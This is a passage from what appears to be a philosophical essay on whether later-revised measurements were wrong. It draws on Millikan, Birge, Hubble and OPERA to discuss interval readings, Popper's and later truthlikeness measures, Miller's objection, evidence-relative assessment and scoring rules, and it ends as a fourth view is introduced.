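Shaffer considers this reply and rejects it. On Williamson's account, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Shaffer imagines a world almost exactly like ours in which the correct value, together with its margin, differs from the reported one by an amount far too small to detect, and argues that the report would be false there. But this assumes that the report has to be right in every digit. If the report means only that the quantity lies between two limits, such a tiny shift would make it false only if the quantity was almost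 exactly at a limit. The argument also concerns what could easily have been false, whereas whether Millikan was wrong depends only on the actual charge.

Reading the claims as intervals restores the distinction between good and bad results. The table applies this reading to the metal block and four values from 1929, with present values for comparison.

| Reported value | Gap, in standard uncertainties | Exact number | Interval of ±1 | Interval of ±2 |
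|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light, Rosa and Dorsey | 0.2 | false | true | true |
| Speed of light, Michelson | 0.6 | false | true | true |
| Metal block (later value 100.3 g) | 1.5 | false | false | true |
| Speed of light, Mercier | 2.1 | false | false | false |
| Planck constant, Birge | 6.7 | false | false | false |

An interval of one standard uncertainty has only about a 68% probability of containing the true value, so this view counts many sound results as wrong. If all 133 input data in the 2022 CODATA adjustment had correct uncertainties and normally distributed errors, about 42 would still miss the true value by more than one standard uncertainty, and about six by more than two. Calling those 42 results wrong is consistent, since a result can be wrong without anyone being at fault. But it is odd when their uncertainties were estimated perfectly, and a verdict that applies to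 about a third of ideal results is not much of a criticism.

One way to avoid this is to make the probability part of the claim, as IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022) does in defining a coverage interval. On this reading a single miss doesn't make the claim false, so the argument about Millikan is no longer enough. A critic would have to show that the probability was wrong. This is easy for Birge's Planck constant if the probability is a success rate, because a correct uncertainty would produce a gap of 6.7 standard uncertainties less than once in ten billion times. If the probability was Birge's degree of belief, the later value does not show that he was wrong.

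A defender of the view can answer that the probability expresses how confident someone is in a claim and isn't part of the claim. A person who is 68% sure that a shop is open, and finds it closed, was wrong about the shop but not necessarily about how sure to be. Which reading is right depends on what the scientist asserted. The difference matters most for small gaps like the block's, where even the choice between one and two standard uncertainties changes the verdict. It matters less for Millikan, because an interval five times as wide as the one he stated would still have missed the current value.

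### How anyone can tell that a value was wrong

Another objection, this one to the second premise, is that nobody knows the true value, so a result can't be compared with it. Grégis calls this the problem of unknowability and illustrates it with the recommended values of the Planck constant since 1941. They converge overall, but on several occasions, such as between 1950 and 1952, the ranges for two successive values don't overlap. By the 1984 definition, some of these values must have been incorrect. The latest value could be incorrect too, so it may seem a poor basis for calling the earlier ones wrong.

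But the example also shows that one can detect an error without knowing the true value. If two ranges for the same constant don't overlap, at least one of them must exclude the true value. This assumes that the constant has only one *true quantity value*, as JCGM says fundamental constants do. Popper argues more generally that inconsistency establishes falsehood, even though we have no criterion of truth.

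Inconsistency between two values doesn't show which one is false. That takes further evidence, which is never conclusive. For the electron's charge, this evidence came from the x-ray measurements. The claim that Millikan's value was wrong is therefore well supported but fallible, like other scientific claims. Rejecting it because it isn't certain would hold it to a stricter standard than the original measurement, which wasn't certain either.

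Such a verdict can also be mistaken. Before Birge corrected Rosa and Dorsey's figure for the speed of light, it agreed with Mercier's, and a physicist could reasonably have concluded that Michelson was wrong. But Michelson's stated range contains the present value. If Michelson's claim was that the speed lay within that range, the physicist's conclusion was false from the start, however reasonable it was.

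## The view that values are wrong by degrees

Isaac Asimov, the science writer and novelist, once wrote in an essay that he was glad to live in a century that understood the basic rules of the universe. A student of English literature wrote to him to object that people in every century had thought they understood the universe, and they had always been wrong. Asimov replied in *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989) that people were wrong to think the Earth was flat and wrong to think it was a sphere, but that anyone who thinks the two beliefs are equally wrong is "wronger than both of them put together".

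On this view, Michelson's value for the speed of light, 3.5 km/s too high, was slightly wrong, and Mercier's, 92 km/s too low, was much more wrong.

Asimov compares accounts of the Earth's shape by how far the surface would depart from flatness over a mile. A flat Earth would follow a level line extended from any point on the ground, while a sphere of the Earth's size drops about 8 inches (0.000126 of a mile) below that line in the first mile. Because the Earth rotates, it bulges at the equator, and on this flattened sphere the drop varies from place to place.

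| Account of the Earth | Drop in the first mile (inches) | Size of the later correction (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | about 8 |
| Sphere | 8 | at most 0.027 |
| Flattened sphere | 7.973 to 8.027 | millionths |

The last correction came from Vanguard I, a satellite launched in 1958, which showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator than north of it.

The student's argument fails because the accounts weren't equally bad, even if every one so far has been false. The flat Earth's error was about 300 times the sphere's. Belief in a flat Earth lasted so long partly because even that error, 8 inches in a mile, was hard to measure with ancient instruments.

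Asimov assumes, though, that the modern account is much closer to the truth than the older ones, since he measures their errors against it. He also expects corrections to keep getting smaller. That has usually been true of the physical constants, but the recommended values of the Planck constant sometimes changed by more than their uncertainties allowed. He chooses to measure the error as a drop over one mile, but the drop grows with the square of the distance and reaches about 1.26 miles after 100 miles. Asimov acknowledges that the small difference adds up, and that nobody can map large areas or navigate long ocean voyages without allowing for it.

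He ends by suggesting that theories are not so much wrong as incomplete. That may be true of the theory that the Earth is a sphere, which later scientists refined, but not of a number. Compared with 299,792 km/s, Mercier's 299,700 km/s has the wrong fifth digit, and adding more digits would not correct it.

### Popper's definition and why it failed

Philosophers use the term "truthlikeness", or "verisimilitude", for closeness to the truth. There are eight planets in the solar system, so "nine" is false, but much closer to the truth than "nine billion". This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), which credits Karl Popper with the first serious attempt to define the idea. Popper thought most scientific theories were false, and needed a way to say that some were still better than others.

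Popper's definition compares what follows from each claim. For example, the claim that the speed of light is 299,796 km/s implies that it is above 299,750 km/s, which is true, and that it is above 299,795 km/s, which is false. Claim A is closer to the truth than claim B if A has all of B's true consequences, B has all of A's false consequences, and the two claims are not the same claim in different words.

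In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition can never rank one false claim above another. The proof is short for claims that fit into a single sentence. Suppose A and B are both false and A is closer to the truth.

1. B must have all of A's false consequences. A is false and follows from itself, so A must follow from B.
2. A must have all of B's true consequences. One of them is "either A is false or B is true", which is true because A is false, and which follows from B. So it must follow from A as well. But if A holds, and either A is false or B is true, then B holds. So B follows from A.

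A and B therefore follow from each other, which makes them the same claim, so A can't be closer to the truth than B.

For two rival measurements, the first step is enough. Michelson's number doesn't follow from Mercier's, so it can't count as closer to the truth under Popper's definition, even though its error is about 26 times smaller.

Popper considered comparing claims only by their true consequences. But then adding anything to a false claim, even something absurd, would bring it closer to the truth. For example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

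One response is to keep the idea of truthlikeness but give up the definition. Johansson (2016), in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, defends an informal notion that compares theories without a formula. He quotes Popper's remark that we sometimes want to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is a better approximation than Newton's. For measured values, however, the obvious quantity to calculate is the distance between the value and the truth.

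### Measuring the distance for numbers and intervals

The theories that replaced Popper's use distances between possibilities instead of lists of consequences. For a single number x and a true value t, the natural distance is |x − t|, the size of the error. Niiniluoto (2021) uses this distance for quantities on a continuous scale in *Approaching probabilistic laws*.

An interval is harder to score because it allows many values, at different distances from the truth. If the metal block's true mass is 100.3 g, the first laboratory's narrow interval (99.8 to 100.2 g) just misses it, and the wide one (99.6 to 100.4 g) contains it. It is not obvious which interval is closer to the truth.

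Philosophers have proposed several answers. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto adds together a penalty for missing the truth and a penalty for vagueness. Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures for nomic and actual truthlikeness*, gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

distance from the truth = γ × d_min + γ′ × d_sum

Here d_min is the distance from the true value to the nearest value the claim allows, as a fraction of the whole range of possible values. The term d_sum is the sum of the distances from the true value to every value the claim allows, divided by the same sum for all possible values. On a continuous scale, integrals replace the sums. The weights γ and γ′ are positive and add up to no more than 1.

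Suppose everyone agreed before the weighing that the block's mass was between 99.3 and 101.3 g. To keep the arithmetic simple, this 2 g range has the true value in the middle. The integral of the distances from the true value over the whole range is then 1.

The narrow interval misses the truth by 0.1 g, so d_min = 0.1/2 = 0.05. Its values are 0.1 to 0.5 g from the truth, so d_sum = (0.5² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.12.

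The wide interval contains the true value, so d_min = 0. It extends from 0.7 g below the true value to 0.1 g above it, so d_sum = (0.7² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.25.

The bare number 100.0 g, without any ± figure, has d_min = 0.3/2 = 0.15. It allows only one value, so d_sum = 0.

| Claim about the block | True or false | Distance if γ = 0.5, γ′ = 0.5 | Distance if γ = 0.8, γ′ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 g exactly | false | 0.075 | 0.120 |
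| 99.8 to 100.2 g | false | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| 99.6 to 100.4 g | true | 0.125 | 0.050 |

With equal weights, the bare number is closest to the truth and the true interval is furthest away. A heavier weight on missing the truth reverses the order. The two intervals tie when γ is 2.6 times γ′.

The order also depends on which values people thought possible beforehand. If the agreed range had been 90.3 to 110.3 g, the distances with equal weights would be 0.0075 for the bare number, 0.0031 for the narrow interval and 0.0013 for the wide interval. The wide interval, which is true, would then be closest.

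The weights express how much someone minds a miss compared with a vague answer, and nothing about the block determines them. People seem to make a similar compromise in ordinary judgements. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster asked people to rank estimates by preference, and they propose that people trade accuracy against informativeness. Kuipers complains that Niiniluoto's weights have no clear basis and that the formula adds two different kinds of quantity, a distance and a ratio of total distances.

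Some measures don't use weights, but they have their own problems. Tichý and the philosopher Graham Oddie use the average distance from the truth of all the values that a claim allows. This is 0.30 g for the narrow interval and 0.31 g for the wide one, so the narrow interval is slightly closer to the truth even though it is false. But if the laboratory cut the wide interval down to 99.6 to 100.3 g, its average distance would rise to 0.35 g, even though it would still contain the truth and would be more informative.

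One of Kuipers's measures divides 1 − d_min by the number of values the claim allows, and higher scores are better. If values are counted in steps of 0.1 g over the original 2 g range, the narrow interval scores 0.95/5, or 0.19, and the wide one scores 1/9, or 0.11. But a report of "99.3 g" with no ± figure scores 0.5, even though it is 1 g too low. A laboratory could therefore raise its score by leaving out the ± figure, which metrologists want it to report.

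This disagreement is typical of the field. The PhilArchive abstract of a 2020 survey by Niiniluoto reports fairly wide agreement on how to rank theories that join several claims with "and", but much less on how to rank false theories that join them with "or". An interval that misses the true value is a false theory of the second kind, because it says that the mass is one value in the interval, or another, and so on.

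Most of the difficulty disappears when the question is whether a value was *wrong*. How wrong a claim was depends only on the distance by which it missed the truth. Whatever the weights, the bare number missed by 0.3 g, the narrow interval by 0.1 g and the wide interval by nothing. With equal weights the wide interval counts as furthest from the truth, but that is because it is vague. Vagueness still matters, because a laboratory could almost always avoid being wrong by reporting "between 0 and 1,000 g", but it is a separate fault.

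### Miller's objection

People can disagree even about which of two numbers is further from the truth. *Truthlikeness for Quantitative Statements* (Niiniluoto, 1982) retells a story about a horse worth 100 crowns, which one person valued at 10 crowns and another at 1,000. Galileo thought the estimates equally bad, since each was wrong by a factor of ten. A priest named Nozzolini thought 1,000 was worse, because it was 900 crowns too high while the other was only 90 too low.

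Sometimes neither ratios nor differences rank wrong answers in the natural way. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, imagines a house with 90 legs in it, all belonging to two-legged people. He thinks 94 is a better answer than 91, because everyone knows that legs come in pairs. He concludes that no single formula can suit every case.

David Miller's objection is more serious, because it doesn't depend on differing intuitions. Restating two estimates in an equivalent form can change which one is closer to the truth. Suppose a pendulum takes 10 s to complete a swing, and two people estimate 5 s and 16 s. The errors are 5 s and 6 s, so the estimate of 5 s is closer. As frequencies, the same estimates are 0.2 and 0.0625 swings per second, and the true value is 0.1. The errors are then 0.1 and 0.0375, so the estimate of 16 s is closer.

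The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with an example about weather. Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Define "minnesotan" weather as hot if and only if rainy, and "arizonan" weather as hot if and only if windy. The actual weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. In these terms, the first forecast is cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan, which is three mistakes. The second is cold, minnesotan and arizonan, which is one.

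The same reversal can happen with ordinary measurements, not just with an artificial word like "Minnesotan". Suppose two laboratories each estimate the masses of a box and its lid. The last two rows follow from the first two by addition.

| Quantity | True mass (g) | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 | 101 | 102 | A |
| Lid | 50 | 51 | 48 | A |
| Box with one lid | 150 | 152 | 150 | B |
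| Box with two such lids | 200 | 203 | 198 | B |

Laboratory A is closer on both separate masses, and laboratory B is closer on both totals. Yet each pair can be calculated from the other, so the two pairs contain the same information.

### Replies to Miller

The problem is limited for a single quantity. If two estimates are both too low or both too high, the closer one stays closer when the quantity is restated, provided the new quantity always rises or always falls as the old one rises. Rosa and Dorsey's and Mercier's values for the speed of light were both too low, so Rosa and Dorsey's is closer whether we compare speeds or the times light takes to travel a kilometre.

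If one estimate is too low and the other too high, switching from speeds to travel times can change which is closer to the truth, but this rarely happens with precise measurements. Rosa and Dorsey's value for the speed of light, after Birge's correction, was 2.5 km/s too low, and Michelson's was 3.5 km/s too high. Switching to travel times would reverse their order only if the two errors were equal to within about one part in 50,000. The order reverses in the pendulum example because the estimates are wrong by tens of per cent.

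One could also follow Galileo and compare ratios. The estimate of 5 s is wrong by a factor of 2 and the estimate of 16 s by a factor of 1.6, and the factors are the same for the frequencies. Ratios therefore rank the pendulum estimates the same way for periods and frequencies, but for the box and its lids the order reverses even with ratios. The same problem could arise for the fundamental constants, because equations link them and physicists can choose which ones to treat as basic.

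The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two more general replies. One is that some properties are more basic in nature than others, and science can discover which. "Hot" and "rainy" might be basic, while "minnesotan" is just an invented combination. A critic may object that we can't estimate truthlikeness until we know which properties are basic, but there might be evidence for that too, such as which properties take part in causes and effects. This reply is plausible for the weather but less convincing for the pendulum, because neither the period nor the frequency seems more basic.

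The other reply is that the two descriptions don't express the same possibilities, since a possibility is partly defined by which others are close to it. No single pair of forecasts then changes order. But this reply would make "the period is 10 s" and "the frequency is 0.1 per second" different claims about the pendulum, which few physicists would accept. The encyclopedia also points out that the reply makes theories with different basic concepts hard to compare.

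Published measurements allow a more modest solution. A laboratory has to specify its measurand, so people can compare errors in that quantity and name it when they do. "Laboratory A was closer on the mass of the lid" is true however anyone restates the results. Miller's argument rules out saying that A was simply closer to the truth, without specifying a quantity.

The size of the errors in Asimov's comparison also depends on the measure used. A sphere's curvature is inversely proportional to its radius, and a flat surface has an infinite radius. The flat Earth is therefore worse than the sphere on either measure, but it is "nearly right" only in curvature. Its error in radius is infinite. The choice of measure can even change which model is more wrong. A sphere with a third of the Earth's radius would drop 24 inches in the first mile, an error of 16 inches, which is twice the flat Earth's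 error. But its radius would be wrong by only about 2,600 miles.

### Whether degrees replace the yes-or-no verdict

Asimov calls right and wrong "fuzzy concepts", but we can still ask whether a value was wrong as well as how wrong it was. His reply to the student depends on the yes-or-no verdict. He first says that people were wrong to think the Earth was flat and wrong to think it was a sphere, and then that one mistake was worse. Just as a train that is five minutes late is still late, a value that is "less wrong" than another still has some error.

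The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the division into truths and falsehoods needs to be "supplemented" with a finer ordering, and this seems right. The distance-based measures keep that division. A claim's d_min is zero when the claim is true and more than zero when it is false, so calculating how far off a claim was also shows whether it was false.

Degrees of error are a useful supplement to judging values right or wrong. Nearly every measured value is false as an exact number, but we can still tell good measurements from bad ones by the size of their errors. We can do this without first deciding whether the scientist meant one standard uncertainty or two.

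Degrees of error are useful only if we can estimate them. Niiniluoto does this by calculating an expected value. We work out how close a claim would be to each possible truth, then average the results, weighting each by its probability on the evidence. This is his reply to the argument that such estimates are either unnecessary, because we already know the truth, or impossible, because we don't. After the second weighing of the block, with its standard uncertainty of 0.02 g, the expected error is 0.30 g for the old value and about 0.016 g for the new one. So we can be confident that the old value was further from the truth, even though we don't know the true mass exactly. If the second balance had an unrecognised fault, these estimates would be wrong too.

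Expected closeness to the truth is different from probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truthlikeness* gives the example of someone who says there are seven planets. We know this is false, so its probability is zero, but it is as close to the truth as a false answer to that question can be. A defender of an old value can therefore admit that it was false and still argue that it was close to the truth.

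However, we cannot judge from the size of an error alone whether the scientist was overconfident. Mercier's speed of light was 0.03% too low, while the first laboratory's value for the block was 0.3% too low. But Mercier's error was 2.1 times his standard uncertainty, and the laboratory's was only 1.5 times its own. His ± figure was therefore a worse guide to the size of his error, even though his value was closer to the truth in relative terms.

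Whether an error matters depends on what people use the value for, not only on its size. Asimov says the flat Earth is wrong enough to discard, which is true for navigators. But for a builder laying a floor 100 feet long, the Earth's curvature makes a difference of only about 0.003 inches. Likewise, the error in Millikan's value for the charge of the electron would not matter in many calculations, but it did in Birge's calculation of the Planck constant.

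## The view that a value is judged by the evidence of its time

In his 1929 review, *Probable Values of the General Physical Constants*, Birge combined six results with a figure for the electron's charge and calculated the Planck constant as 6.547 × 10⁻²⁷ erg seconds, with a probable error of 0.008 in the same units. The present value is about ten probable errors higher, but the same calculation with the same inputs still gives 6.547. If Birge meant that this was the value best supported by the measurements available in 1929, his claim is still correct.

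The same argument applies to any value that someone offers as the best current one:

1. "The best current value is x ± u" means that the evidence available at the stated date supports x better than any other value, and supports a spread of u around it.
2. The evidence available at that date did support x and u.

The statement was therefore true. Later measurements add to the evidence, but they can't change what the earlier evidence supported.

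### Why new evidence doesn't refute an old assessment

Roush (2012), in *Fallibility and Authority*, explains the logic with an old example. Before Europeans reached Australia, they had seen thousands of swans, all white. They were justified in concluding that all swans are white, although Australia has black ones. Even without seeing a black swan, they would have had weaker justification if they had noticed that colour often varies within other species.

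Whenever people reason from incomplete evidence, the probability of a claim can rise and fall as evidence accumulates, and the appropriate degree of confidence changes with it. So a change of mind doesn't show that the earlier belief was unjustified. Roush adds that it would be suspicious if scientists never revised their views, since that would suggest they weren't learning anything.

By the same reasoning, scientists can stand by each of their values and still expect some to be false. Someone who is 99% sure of each of 300 independent values should be about 95% sure that at least one is false, but this is no reason to withdraw any particular value.

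But Roush says that the belief about swans was justified *and false*. To conclude that it was not mistaken, one must also assume that the person was only reporting on the evidence.

The best reason for judging a value by the evidence of its time is that scientists can try to publish the true value only by publishing the one their evidence supports. A physicist who had announced 6.626 for the Planck constant in 1929 without new measurements would have had the right number but no good reason for it, and other physicists would have been right to ignore the announcement. It seems odd to call that physicist correct and Birge mistaken.

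Someone who thinks false values are wrong can answer that the Planck constant had a true value even when nobody knew it, and that 6.547 was not that value. The number was wrong in that sense, but whether Birge's statement was also wrong depends on whether "6.547, with a probable error of 0.008" is a claim about the Planck constant or about the evidence for it. Metrologists have changed their official answer to that question since the 1980s.

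### How metrology moved towards this reading

In the late 1970s, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures asked 32 national laboratories how to express uncertainty. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an international procedure, but they didn't agree on one. De Courtenay and Grégis trace the difficulty to systematic errors.

Suppose the first laboratory adjusts its balance with a reference weight whose certificate gives its mass only as between 99.9 and 100.1 g. When the laboratory weighs the block repeatedly, the readings scatter, with a standard uncertainty of 0.19 g. The reference weight has one mass, and if that mass is not exactly 100 g, it shifts every reading by the same amount. On the traditional view, a probability is the frequency with which something happens in a long series of trials. The laboratory then can't assign a probability to the weight's mass being in one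 part of the range, so it has to report two uncertainties that it can't combine.

The guide that metrologists published in 1993 solved the problem by treating probability as a degree of belief. If the laboratory has no reason to prefer one value between the limits, it treats them all as equally probable. The standard deviation of such a distribution is half its width divided by √3, or 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058 g. The laboratory can then combine the two figures:

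√(0.19² + 0.058²) ≈ 0.20 g

The 0.058 g describes the laboratory's uncertainty about the reference weight's mass, not variation in the weight itself. So the final figure of 0.20 g at least partly describes what the laboratory knows.

JCGM applies this interpretation to scatter as well, describing both kinds of probability distribution in its guide as models that represent "the state of our knowledge". It also warns against assuming that scatter is the more reliable basis for estimating uncertainty. An uncertainty estimated from the scatter of ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%.

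*Expression of Uncertainty* (1993), the guide's first edition, already had an annex comparing two views of uncertainty. In the current version of that annex, JCGM shows that a laboratory gets the same numbers whether it works with errors and true values or with the values it can reasonably attribute to the quantity. The numbers agree only if probability means degree of belief. JCGM concludes that its own approach makes any mention of error "entirely unnecessary".

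Some statisticians complained that the guide mixed two incompatible kinds of probability. Many metrologists responded by treating all probabilities as degrees of belief, and a supplement to the guide developed this approach in 2008. In this Bayesian approach, a laboratory states what it believes about each quantity before the measurement, then uses the readings to update those beliefs.

The international vocabulary also changed. According to its third edition, the newer approach aims to assign a range of reasonable values, assuming that nobody made a mistake in the measurement, and no longer to get as close as possible to a single true value. The JCGM's entry for *measurement uncertainty* in that vocabulary defines it as the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand, "based on the information used". Two laboratories with different information can therefore report different uncertainties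 for the same block without contradicting each other.

The current texts still refer to the object being measured, though. The 2023 introduction to JCGM's guide says that the most complete result is a probability distribution for the measurand, in terms of the information used, but it also says that a measurement produces an estimate of the true value. Grégis quotes a definition that metrologists considered for the vocabulary's fourth edition, in which uncertainty describes how well the true value "is believed to be known". On these wordings, the ± figure describes the laboratory's knowledge of the block. The texts therefore support the evidence-based reading well for the ± figure, but less well for the number in front of it.

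### Norton's case for knowledge without truth

Norton's draft chapter *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* approaches the issue through the definition of knowledge. "Small-e empiricism" is Norton's term for the doctrine that only experience can support a claim about how the world happens to be. Such support is always fallible, and nobody has a separate way to check whether a well-supported claim is true.

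Norton illustrates this with a story about a ruler who builds a Library of Truth and posts a guard to admit only works that are certain to be true. A year later the shelves are empty. Meanwhile, the scholars have secretly filled another library with works that are merely well justified, and it serves people for generations.

Norton thinks a good definition of knowledge should let us say which parts of our best science are knowledge. If knowledge has to be true, we can say only that some parts probably qualify, without knowing which. He therefore drops the truth requirement and asks only for strong support. He would be equally content to stop using "knowledge" as a technical term.

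This proposal changes one verdict on a revised value and leaves another in place. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances. His constant of proportionality was 500 km/s per megaparsec, a distance of about 3.3 million light years. The later value is roughly 70. Hubble had estimated distances with Cepheids, a kind of star whose brightness varies regularly. He did not know that there was more than one type, and assumed the wrong one. Suppose this made all his distances *d* too small by the same factor *k*. Then

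speed = 500 × *d* = (500/*k*) × (*k* × *d*)

The constant falls when astronomers correct the distances, but speed is still proportional to distance. Hubble's law survived and his constant did not.

Under Norton's definition, the figure of 500 could have been scientific knowledge in 1929 if the evidence for it was strong, even though the figure was false. A critic who accepts this definition cannot infer from the figure's falsity that astronomers in 1929 did not have knowledge.

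Norton gives six more historical cases in which a scientist reached a lasting result by a route that later scientists found faulty.

| Scientist | Result that later scientists kept | Fault they found in the route to it |
|---|---|---|
| James Bradley, 1729 | The Earth's motion shifts the apparent positions of stars | Added velocities by Newton's rule, which fails for light |
| John Dalton, 1808 | Each element has its own kind of atom | Used rules that made water HO instead of H₂O |
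| Sadi Carnot, 1824 | The greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on two temperatures | Treated heat as a substance that engines never use up |
| J. J. Thomson, 1897 | Cathode rays consist of electrons | Argued that the rays could not be waves |
| Niels Bohr, 1913 | Electrons in atoms have separate, stable energy levels | Relied on a theory that ruled out stable orbits |
| Albert Einstein, 1915 | General relativity | Relied on two principles that do not hold in the finished theory |

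Norton compares these cases to someone who reads noon from a stopped clock when it happens to be noon. That person's belief is justified and true, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge, because it is true by luck. The same reasoning would imply that Hubble did not know even the law named after him. Norton is not worried by such cases, because the result was right and later scientists corrected the rest.

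### The reply that knowledge still has to be true

Most philosophers who write about knowledge hold that a claim must be true to be known. Norton quotes one of them, Baron Reed, who says that a fallibilist allows people to know something that "could have been false". On Reed's account, a physicist can know the speed of light from evidence that leaves room for error, provided there was no error.

Reed's position also suggests an answer to the story of the library. A claim can meet a condition even if no one can certify that it does. For example, a coin is genuine only if the mint struck it, and a dealer may own many genuine coins without ever being completely certain that the mint struck them. The ruler's shelves were bare because the guard required claims to be assured as well as true.

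The choice between the two definitions depends partly on their use. A committee deciding which values to print can go only by the strength of the evidence, so it loses nothing by adopting Norton's definition. A historian describing 1929 has later evidence about the Planck constant and can sensibly say that physicists thought they knew its value but didn't.

Norton's view faces a more serious difficulty. He drops truth because nobody can be certain of it, but the same may be true of strong support. On his theory of induction, how strongly evidence supports a claim depends on facts about the subject. Hubble's observations supported a constant of 500 only if his Cepheids were of the type he assumed, and they weren't. So it is unclear whether the evidence supported 500 or only seemed to. Norton accepts in a footnote that when scientists revise their view of the facts, they must also revise their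 view of which claims the evidence supported.

That concession weakens the defence of old values. If later discoveries can show that the evidence available in 1929 did not support a value, they can also change whether it counts as the best current value in 1929. To avoid this, a defender has to make support depend on what scientists had good reason to believe about Cepheids, whether or not it was true. This is closer to Roush's position that justification depends on the evidence people have, not on what an all-knowing God would have said. It seems the better choice for anyone who wants to judge a value by the evidence of its time.

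### Scoring a single estimate

A probabilistic version of the view replaces "right" and "wrong" with a score. A report of 100.0 g with a standard uncertainty *u* gives a probability density to every possible mass, which is the height of the bell curve at that mass. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the density at the true mass. For a normal distribution and a value that misses the true mass by *d*,

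score = −ln(*u*√(2π)) − *d*²/(2*u*²)

Higher scores are better. The first term lowers the score of a vague report, and the second lowers the score of a report that misses by many times its stated uncertainty. Unlike Niiniluoto's measure of distance from the truth, the formula has no weights to choose. Changing from grams to another unit adds the same amount to every score, so only differences between scores matter.

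Suppose that two laboratories both report 100.0 g, one with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 g and the other with 0.5 g.

| True mass | Score for 0.2 g | Score for 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|
| 100.0 g | 0.69 | −0.23 |
| 100.3 g | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| 101.0 g | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The more confident laboratory's ± figure does better if the reported value is within about 0.295 g of the true mass. A true mass of 100.3 g is almost exactly that far away, so it gives hardly any reason to prefer one ± figure to the other. A true mass of 101.0 g gives a very strong reason to prefer the second laboratory's figure, because its probability density there was about 14,500 times the first's.

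The score also encourages honesty. Suppose the laboratory's real beliefs about the mass have a standard deviation *s* around 100.0 g. The average of *d*² is then *s*², and the score that the laboratory should expect from reporting *u* is

expected score = −ln(*u*√(2π)) − *s*²/(2*u*²)

The expected score is highest when the reported uncertainty, *u*, equals the uncertainty the laboratory believes, *s*. A laboratory that believes its uncertainty is 0.5 g can expect a score of −0.7 if it reports that figure and −2.4 if it reports 0.2 g. Reporting a larger uncertainty than it believes would also lower its expected score.

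A report can get a bad score even if the evidence supported it, because the score depends on the actual mass and the evidence may have been misleading. But a score of −11.8 is bad enough to raise doubts about the stated uncertainty. When the first laboratory relied on a reference weight with a wrong certificate, the evidence supported 100.0 g. It is less clear that the evidence supported an uncertainty of 0.2 g, because laboratories know that certificates are sometimes wrong and that balances can have hidden faults.

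Suppose the laboratory had given a 10% chance to some such fault, and had put its standard uncertainty in that case at 1 g. Its beliefs would then be a mixture of a narrow bell curve with 90% of the weight and a wide one with 10%. That mixture scores 0.61 if the true mass is 100.0 g, −0.48 if it is 100.3 g and −3.7 if it is 101.0 g. Allowing for a hidden fault lowers the score by less than 0.1 in the first two cases and raises it by about 8 in the third. How large the allowance should be depends on how often laboratories have overlooked such faults in the past.

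A critic can judge the ± figure by the evidence of its time and still find it too small, because the laboratory had reason to expect occasional faults, even though it had no reason to suspect this particular fault.

### Whether anything could refute such a value

One objection to this view is that scientists could never be shown wrong, because no later measurement can contradict a value that describes only the evidence at an earlier date. De Courtenay and Grégis object similarly to intervals that state a degree of belief. They argue that such an interval is neither true nor false and that nobody can test it, so other people can accept it only as testimony.

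But a claim about what the evidence supports can be false. If the laboratory's logbook showed that the balance read a gram low, then 100.0 g was not the value best supported by the evidence, and anyone who reads the logbook can show this. A critic can also challenge Birge's probable error of 4 km/s for the speed of light using only the evidence available in 1929, because the figure leaves out the chance that he was wrong to drop Mercier's result. A later measurement can't refute such claims by itself, but it can give people a reason to recheck the original evidence.

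OPERA's 2011 report of faster-than-light neutrinos is a harder test of this view. If a stated uncertainty describes what the experimenters believe, they should be willing to bet on their result at the corresponding odds. Many physicists, including some of OPERA's own members, would not have taken that bet. After faults were found in the experiment, Sergio Bertolucci, CERN's director of research, said the outcome was "what we all expected deep down".

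This reading makes OPERA's stated uncertainty wrong on the day of the announcement, before anyone had found a fault. That also seems unfair, because physicists calculate an uncertainty from the sources of error they have identified, and the figure doesn't include a general suspicion that something else has gone wrong.

Grégis therefore adds to the definition the condition that no unknown error remains. Similarly, under JCGM's guide, the uncertainty reliably measures the possible error only if there is a sound basis for believing that nobody has overlooked a significant systematic effect.

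The amendment fits OPERA, but it brings back the objection about refutation. Whenever a later value falls far outside the stated range, the experimenters can say that an unknown error must have remained. In OPERA's case this was a real explanation, because physicists found the faults. If nobody finds a fault, saying "there was an unknown error" only restates that the two values disagree.

The solution is to ask also how likely it is that no unknown error remains. A full statement of the evidence has to include this probability, and the amended ± figure doesn't. Suppose that before the experiment a physicist gave one chance in a million to neutrinos travelling at the reported speed, and one chance in a hundred to a hidden fault that would produce the same reading. Once the reading appears, the fault is 10,000 times as probable as the faster-than-light neutrinos.

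Given these odds, the speed OPERA reported was never the best current value for the speed of neutrinos. The evidence available in 2011 included decades of support for the theory of relativity as well as OPERA's own data, and together they pointed to a fault. Birge's 1929 value for the Planck constant was also false, but the evidence of its time supported it. Six methods had given nearly the same value, and Birge had no comparable warning of a fault.

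## The view that values are published so that their errors can be found

In 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that its neutrinos had travelled faster than light. They seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second early, with a stated uncertainty of about 10 billionths. Members of the collaboration had looked for a fault for months without finding one, and they wanted other groups to examine the experiment and repeat the measurement, not to adopt the new speed. The main fault turned out to be a badly connected optical fibre.

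If the members who doubted the result had persuaded the others to raise the uncertainty to 60 billionths of a second, the measurement would have been compatible with the speed of light. People outside the collaboration would then have had little reason to look for a fault.

The fourth view of revised values generalises from cases like this:

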